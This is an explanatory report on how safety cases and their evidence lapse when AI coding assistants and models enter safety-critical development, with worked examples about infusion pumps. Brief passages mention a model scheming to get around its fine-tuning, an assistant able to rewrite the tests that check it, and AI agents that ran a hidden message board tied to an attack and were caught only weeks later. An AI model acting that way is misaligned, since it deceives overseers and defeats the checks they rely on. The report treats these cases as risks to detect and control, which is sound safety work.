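| An overloaded reviewer complains | Human nature | Only if a person still does the reading | The absence of complaints | An automatic count of changes per reviewer |
| The author and reviewer stay the same from one release to the next | Low staff turnover | No, the vendor can replace the model | Measurements made with an earlier model | A record of the model version, and a new measurement after each update |

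The fifth row is the most dangerous. Suppose an engineer enters one drug's dosing in milligrams instead of micrograms, and the pump uses that entry for both the suggestion and the limit. The pump then suggests a dose a thousand times too high, and the limit allows that dose. On the old pump, the patient was safe even if the limit was wrong, as long as the nurse entered the right dose from the prescription.

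Review records from before the switch to the assistant are still good evidence for code that nobody has changed since, and manifests would show which code that is. The suggestion feature has a wider effect because it changes the nurse's check on every pump that has the feature, however old the rest of the code is.

A rough calculation can help the manufacturer decide what to repair first. If review, tests and nurse each used to miss a tenth of dose-limit errors, independently, then out of 1,000 errors ten would reach the ward and one would reach a patient. If the assistant's misunderstanding now affects the code, the review and the tests alike in 5% of cases, 50 errors pass both review and tests. If review and tests each miss 5% of the other 950 independently, about two more get through. Each of these two checks alone misses 9.75% of the errors, slightly fewer than before, but 52 errors now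 reach the ward. If nurses who see a suggestion miss half of these instead of a tenth, 26 reach patients.

| Repair | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Nurses enter a dose before they see the suggestion | 5 |
| Testers write the expected results without the assistant | 5 |
| Both | 1 |

This assumes that a repaired check goes back to missing a tenth of errors, independently of the others. The figures are made up, and a manufacturer would have to measure its own. But they show why measuring each check separately isn't enough, since the review and the tests would both appear to have improved.

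### How much confidence is left?

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time). They applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of its claims is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This claim depends on seven components, one of which is that a successful shutdown drill represents what would happen in a real emergency.

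They combined the confidence in the components in two ways. One is to multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The other is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit however the components are related. To reach 95% for the fragment, both methods require about 99.3% for each of the seven:

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

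The calculation was also run with more ordinary illustrative figures, such as 60% for the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Multiplying these figures gave about 20% confidence in the fragment, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for any claim that involves a forecast, and a whole safety case has many more than seven components.

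If one of the seven components falls to 60% and the other six stay at 99.3%, the same multiplication gives about 57% instead of 95%.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that every extra claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case looks weaker. If the pump's safety case had three claims at 99% each, its total would be 97%. Adding four previously unwritten assumptions, also at 99% each, would reduce it to 93%, although the pump would be as safe as before. A company that has to reach a target figure therefore has a reason not to look for unwritten assumptions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reliable numbers are hard to get but that trying to get them can still improve the case, which seems right.

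They were less cautious about where the numbers might come from. They asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of the model GPT-4o-mini with different job titles, to estimate probabilities over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then estimated a 62% to 73% chance that each of seven of the template's eight defeaters was real. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning.

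These estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs, which Barrett and colleagues see as an advantage. This consistency makes the method reproducible, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because fifty copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. The forecasting test is better evidence of accuracy, although nobody can check the defeater estimates against outcomes in the same way.

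### Can language models find the defeaters?

Several groups have used language models to look for defeaters, as *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes. In one trial that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors judged that the model had fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had already identified.

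Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, measured how many false alarms a model raises, which matching an existing list doesn't show. They used 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The cases' developers confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument. In a talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reported that only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Most of the rest were presumably too vague, already addressed or not worth adding.

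Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm in this task, because a false defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is fair for any single defeater, but engineers who must reject three for every one they keep may start to skim them, as nurses start to ignore a pump that gives too many warnings.

The 25% also depends on who is judging. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares the scores that two experts gave the same defeaters for how well each one described the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the reasons given in the cruise control case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters. Both gave high marks to most of them, so they would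 be expected to agree at least that often by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training a classifier to do the scoring. It performed well on their main accuracy measure, averaging 0.84 out of 1. But they trained it on the defeaters that the two experts had agreed about, which are probably the easier ones. The classifier can make scores more consistent, but it doesn't settle which expert was right when they disagreed.

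In a trial that gave models more of the reviewer's job, Yu and colleagues had four of them review whole assurance cases against formal criteria. The reviews were often useful, but some contained invented problems or were too generic to help, and the team concluded that people still need to refine them. *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, proposes using a model for the tracing itself, since a model can read the text of an argument and doesn't need recorded links. This could in principle get around the main limit of GSN-IA. But so far Viger has reported success only on tightly constrained changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another.

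Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, reviewed 14 publications on language models and assurance arguments and found that none had shown that the models were effective. They object that many trials used published examples that the models may have seen in training, and that small academic examples lack much of what real certification requires. The second objection applies less to the CERN case, which has 506 nodes. The trials that reported hit rates all date from May 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better, but they are also more likely to have seen the published examples.

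### Has any method found what experts miss?

None of these studies has tested whether a method finds lapsed assumptions that experts overlook. The trials looked for weaknesses in an existing argument, but did not change the work around a system to see who noticed that assumptions had lapsed.

The closest evidence on language models is a user study that Viger describes, in which eight practitioners developed safety cases with a model's help. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from the practitioners. A model can therefore add to what a small group of practitioners finds, but would be a poor replacement for them. The study doesn't show that the practitioners would have missed the extra defeaters if they had spent longer looking or asked another colleague.

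The evidence on eliminative argumentation is similar. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how four people built the CERN case from public documents in 91.9 days and found defeaters that the documents did not discuss. CERN's experts confirmed all of these and added only a handful. This is impressive for outsiders, though three of the four worked for a company that had audited parts of the same system years earlier. But the people who run the machine may already have known about these defeaters, so the result shows that the method can recover much of what experts know, not that it can go beyond it.

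Barrett and colleagues cite one case in which outsiders found something that the developers had apparently missed. External reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident, and a participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. This single anecdote supports using independent reviewers more than it supports any particular technique.

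A manufacturer could run the missing experiment on its own safety case. It would describe a dozen changes to the workflow, some harmless and some not, and ask several teams to identify the ones that break an assumption. One team could use a language model, another guide words and a third only its own judgement. Graydon and Lehman suggest also testing a plain checklist of common defeaters, which would take almost no effort. The harmless changes are needed to measure false alarms. Without them, a team that marked every change as breaking an assumption would get a perfect score.

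## How can a lapse be noticed after deployment, and what can be kept?

A company can analyse a change beforehand only if it knows the change is coming. A vendor can replace a model overnight, and a reviewer's workload can grow over a year without anyone deciding to increase it. To catch these lapses, the company has to keep checking its assumptions while the system is in use, and it needs to decide in advance what to do if one fails.

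### Attaching a signal to an assumption

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. Each indicator specifies the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what action follows if it no longer holds. Someone must also be responsible for the check and the action, and Leveson suggests an independent organisation rather than project managers who face conflicting pressures. She wants the action plan written before the assumption fails, because people tend to avoid or deny bad news.

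Her example is the independent authority that reviewed safety decisions in NASA's shuttle programme after the loss of Columbia. If its approvals took too long, engineers might start working around it. Approval time is a useful indicator because it would rise before anyone skipped a review.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without trying to estimate how likely that is. She cites the Boeing 787's batteries, for which engineers assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Her question also suits AI. In 2020 an infusion pump manufacturer could not have reliably calculated the probability that a model would soon be reviewing its code, but it could have agreed that this was possible.

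The table shows what the manufacturer's indicators might look like. The thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has time to read every change | Changes approved per reviewer per day | More than 12 | Head of quality | Stop approvals until a second reviewer is available |
| The reviewer catches the assistant's errors | Misses among 20 planted errors each month | 5 or more | Independent test team | An engineer without the assistant reviews dose limits |
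| The coding model stays the same | Version recorded with each change | Any difference | Tool administrator | Repeat the planted-error test before further use |
| Nurses notice a wrong suggested dose | Wrong suggestions accepted in simulations | More than 1 in 10 | Clinical safety officer | Switch off suggestions |

The threshold in the second row is a compromise between catching a lapse quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the reviewer normally misses one error in ten, chance alone will produce five or more misses in about 4% of months, about one false alarm every two years. If the miss rate rises to three in ten, the alarm will go off in 76% of months, so the manufacturer will usually notice within a month or two. Lowering the threshold to four misses would raise that 76% to 89%, but would make false alarms three times as common.

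People can also move a threshold for the wrong reasons. Leveson describes the chemical plant at Bhopal, India, where a gas release in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. When staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, they also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, which removed the early warning. A change to a threshold therefore needs as much scrutiny as a change to the claim it protects.

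### Indicators linked to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a version of this. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim counts as violated. But a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, so normal indicators don't prove that the safety case still holds.

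The standard requires companies to track leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as lagging ones, such as accident counts. (In Kopanitsa's four clinical systems, missing inputs similarly gave earlier warning than patients' outcomes did.) Companies can respond by lowering the vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain areas or grounding the whole fleet. Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. For example, if an accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the set of indicators is incomplete.

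A dynamic safety case goes further by updating the argument itself as operating data arrive. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli on the need for such updates, but notes that the earlier paper did not consider how to make them for machine-learning components.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show one way to do it. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

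belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of successes and s the number of failures. Their example is a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

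Adding new results to the old totals would make this measure slow to react. If the model missed 20 of the next 100 cones, almost five times its earlier rate, the pooled estimate of its success rate would fall only from 95.6% to 95.0%, because the old tests far outnumber the new ones. If the roadworks have changed, those old tests may no longer be relevant. Herd and colleagues therefore depart from the usual Bayesian calculation. In their method, confidence grows slowly while the indicator stays within its limit, and a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. This makes the result harder to defend as a probability, but more useful as a warning that performance has dropped.

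Their demonstration took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is available. A car on a real road has no such data, so it can't count the cones it has missed. Picardi and colleagues suggest indirect checks, such as comparing several sensors or using the car's location. For instance, if a car on a British motorway detects a 30 mph sign, the detection is probably wrong.

### How long does it take to notice?

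A company can have many indicators and still not know whether they work. Dykstra proposes testing them with two measures. Evidence linkage measures whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. Invalidation latency measures how long it takes, after a change, to recognize that earlier evidence no longer applies.

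An auditor measures the latency by deliberately making a change and watching how the organisation responds. Dykstra's examples include updating a software dependency, altering a prompt and changing a tool's permissions. The organisation should identify which claims are affected and which evidence has lapsed, reduce the AI system's authority if necessary, and update its record of what remains unknown.

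At the pump manufacturer, an auditor might work on an isolated copy of the development system and give the coding assistant permission to edit the tests. Suppose the auditor does this at 9 a.m. on Monday and a monitoring program logs the new permission at 9:05, but nobody connects it with the safety case until the following Monday. The latency is then a week, because it runs until someone makes that connection. A reviewer who approves 12 changes a day would have approved 60 in that time, relying on tests that the assistant could have rewritten. A real delay of this kind occurred with OpenAI's agents. An alert in June revealed their message board about three weeks before OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

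The drill should include some harmless changes, because otherwise a team could score well on latency by suspending everything after any change. The drill also tests only the kinds of change the auditor thinks of. Dykstra proposes these drills but doesn't report running one, and he acknowledges that how to detect a lapse and trace the affected claims remains largely unspecified.

### Rerunning only the affected parts

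Once a company knows what has changed, software can renew some of the evidence. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, describe a working system that does this and apply it to a self-parking car. The Evidential Tool Bus stores an argument as logical rules, each stating that a goal holds if certain smaller goals hold. To check the lowest goals, the system runs testing or analysis tools and records their output. If a step fails, the system reports which one.

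The main safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. If engineers edit the requirements, the system works out which goals depend on them. It always reruns the directly affected goals, which here include checking the requirements and translating them into a formal specification. It reruns indirectly affected goals, such as the safety of the planning software, only if rerunning the directly affected ones produced a different result. An edit that leaves the formal specification unchanged might therefore need no new driving simulations.

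This goes beyond GSN-IA, a tracing algorithm that marks evidence for rechecking but leaves the work to people. Engineers must still write and validate the rules by hand. Sorokin and colleagues found this manageable for simple arguments, but they did not build a complete safety case and give no figures for the time or money saved.

The system can renew only evidence that a tool can produce, so it can't repeat a nurse's judgement or a reviewer's careful reading. It could also renew bad evidence. If the pump's tests were written from its code, rerunning them would produce a newly dated report with the same mistake.

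### Four ways to repair the argument

When an assumption breaks, the company can keep using the AI component if it narrows the component's role until the assumption holds again, gathers new evidence for the same claim, or weakens the claim. Or it can withdraw the component.

| Repair | Example for the pump | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the role | The assistant drafts dose limits but no longer reviews them | Engineers have the time and skill to review them unaided |
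| Gather new evidence | The manufacturer measures how often author and reviewer fail together | The test errors resemble real ones |
| Weaken the claim | The claim covers only drugs whose limits a pharmacist has confirmed | Hospitals learn of the new limit and follow it |
| Withdraw the component | The pump stops suggesting doses | Nurses can still work from the prescription |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. In the trial's safety case, any update to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions suspends the agent's right to merge code. The agent can still propose changes while the company revalidates it. The company can therefore restrict the agent quickly and keep some of its benefits.

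The company had also inherited, from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, the assumption that oversight which works on human employees would work equally well on AI. No measurement could confirm or refute this, so the team replaced it with the testable claim that the company's checks catch a specified share of deliberately planted harmful changes. They had not yet gathered evidence for the new claim. A machine-checked proof could supply such missing evidence where the property is precise enough.

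Weakening a claim can be the most honest way to repair an argument. The London breast screening study gave little support to the claim that the model helps find cancers earlier, but reasonable support to the claim that it maintains detection with fewer readers. A hospital could keep using the model on the basis of the second claim, but it should then tell anyone who approved the purchase because of the first that it no longer relies on that claim.

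Withdrawing a component doesn't undo the work it has already done. Barrett and colleagues point out that suspending a coding agent leaves its code in products that have already shipped. Their fictional company would have to audit those products and perhaps recall them.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guidance yet on whether to gather new data, relabel existing data or restrict a model's scope. Narrowing the component's role is usually a sensible first step, since a company can do it quickly and reverse it later. It also gives people time to gather evidence, which they can then use to decide whether to restore the role, weaken the claim or withdraw the component.

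### What can a retrained model keep?

Retraining in response to changed data produces a new model, and even a small change in training data can have unpredictable effects. Current practice would therefore require a full reassessment. Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, in which the company reassesses some parts of the safety case and keeps the rest.

The proposal builds on a six-stage process called AMLAS. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the stages cover the scope of the assessment, the model's safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Transfer assurance itself has three steps:

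1. **Initial development:** the developers build the safety case and derive monitors from its assumptions. If they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, a monitor looks for voices that are not adult.
2. **Change analysis:** when a monitor gives a warning, people decide whether to update the model, the safety case or both. An operating restriction may be enough.
3. **Redevelopment:** the developers retrain the model if necessary, repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors.

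A monitor can detect a lapse even when the model's accuracy has not changed. In one of Picardi and colleagues' examples, a classifier is right 87% of the time and encounters a certain kind of object once every ten hours, so it would make about one mistake every 77 hours. If it encountered the object every two hours instead, it would make about one mistake every 15 hours, and the original risk assessment would be wrong.

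The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze parts of a neural network and retrain the others. If a new type of object appears, they may need to justify only the new data and labels, and can keep the earlier work on the old data. Keeping the old test results would be riskier because the retrained parts can change the model's answers to familiar inputs, so the developers should repeat those tests.

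Transfer assurance is still a proposal. Picardi and colleagues say they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. AMLAS mainly addresses traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, so it is less useful for a coding assistant.

### Does the person deciding still understand the system?

Whoever chooses a repair has to understand the system, and a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that we can no longer safely assume this, because AI can produce a coherent document that nobody fully understands, and people under time pressure may not examine it closely.

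Their proposal, published in August 2026, adds two documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It covers the evidence, any simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful, and any disagreement with outside sources. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision.

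The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of the alternatives. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it and say how it might need revising. One proposed test is to defend the safety case without AI assistance. Another is to respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw.

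Nobody can understand every detail, so the decision-maker may rely on others but must say why that is reasonable. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, an executive might not need to know how a monitoring program works but would need to know what happens if it fails.

In the trial, four people with different backgrounds spent 12 weeks applying the method, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Their analysis changed the decision from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to keep investing in the controls it would need. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of the case, although they had worked on it themselves.

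That is encouraging, but the people who judged the method had helped develop it, and no other team worked on the same case without it. The same people designed tests of understanding but did not take them, so the trial doesn't show whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has only read it.

### Does upkeep cost too much?

Some upkeep of the safety argument is hard to avoid, at least for road vehicles, though a company could reasonably object that all this monitoring would be expensive and turn into paperwork. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the means to update a safety argument during operation as a requirement, and cites a warning in an ISO specification that operating conditions can affect whether an argument remains valid.

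Published figures on effort are sparse:

| Case | Figure |
|---|---|
| NASA's shuttle programme before the loss of Columbia | 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the accident |
| Analysis of NASA's later safety authority | 250 potential risks, most of which needed no continual assessment |
| A drinking water plant | 43 warning signs, 37 of them new; the plant adopted 14 |
| The fictional robotics company | Four people for 12 weeks, with the case still incomplete |

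The first three come from Leveson. In response to the objection about cost, she argues that engineers already consider most of these assumptions during development and only have to write them down. She did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and found the effort reasonable, though she accepts that her experience isn't scientific proof. None of these figures measures the cost of running a programme for several years or the number of accidents it prevented.

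The NASA figures suggest that monitoring more things would not solve the problem. The water plant's approach is more promising, because a structured search found many possible signals and the staff kept only those they considered important. A company can also save effort by checking occasionally that a process still works instead of monitoring every assumption behind it. Monitoring the eight pump assumptions traced earlier, at half an hour each per month, would take 48 hours a year, slightly less than one engineer in Borg and colleagues' study typically spent on change impact analysis. Planted-error tests and simulations with nurses would take more time.

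Renewing evidence is probably the larger expense. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that a change or a persistent alert affects. It then helps decide which evidence to renew first, using cost labels that engineers assigned in advance. A company using these labels should also consider how much depends on each piece of evidence, or it may renew the cheap reports and put off an expensive trial that matters more.

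Reports can record problems without leading anyone to correct them. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit recorded most of the practices that led directly to it. The company did not make sure that anyone corrected them, so another report would not have helped. An unannounced drill is a better check because it shows whether a warning leads anyone to stop an approval, restrict a tool or repeat a test.
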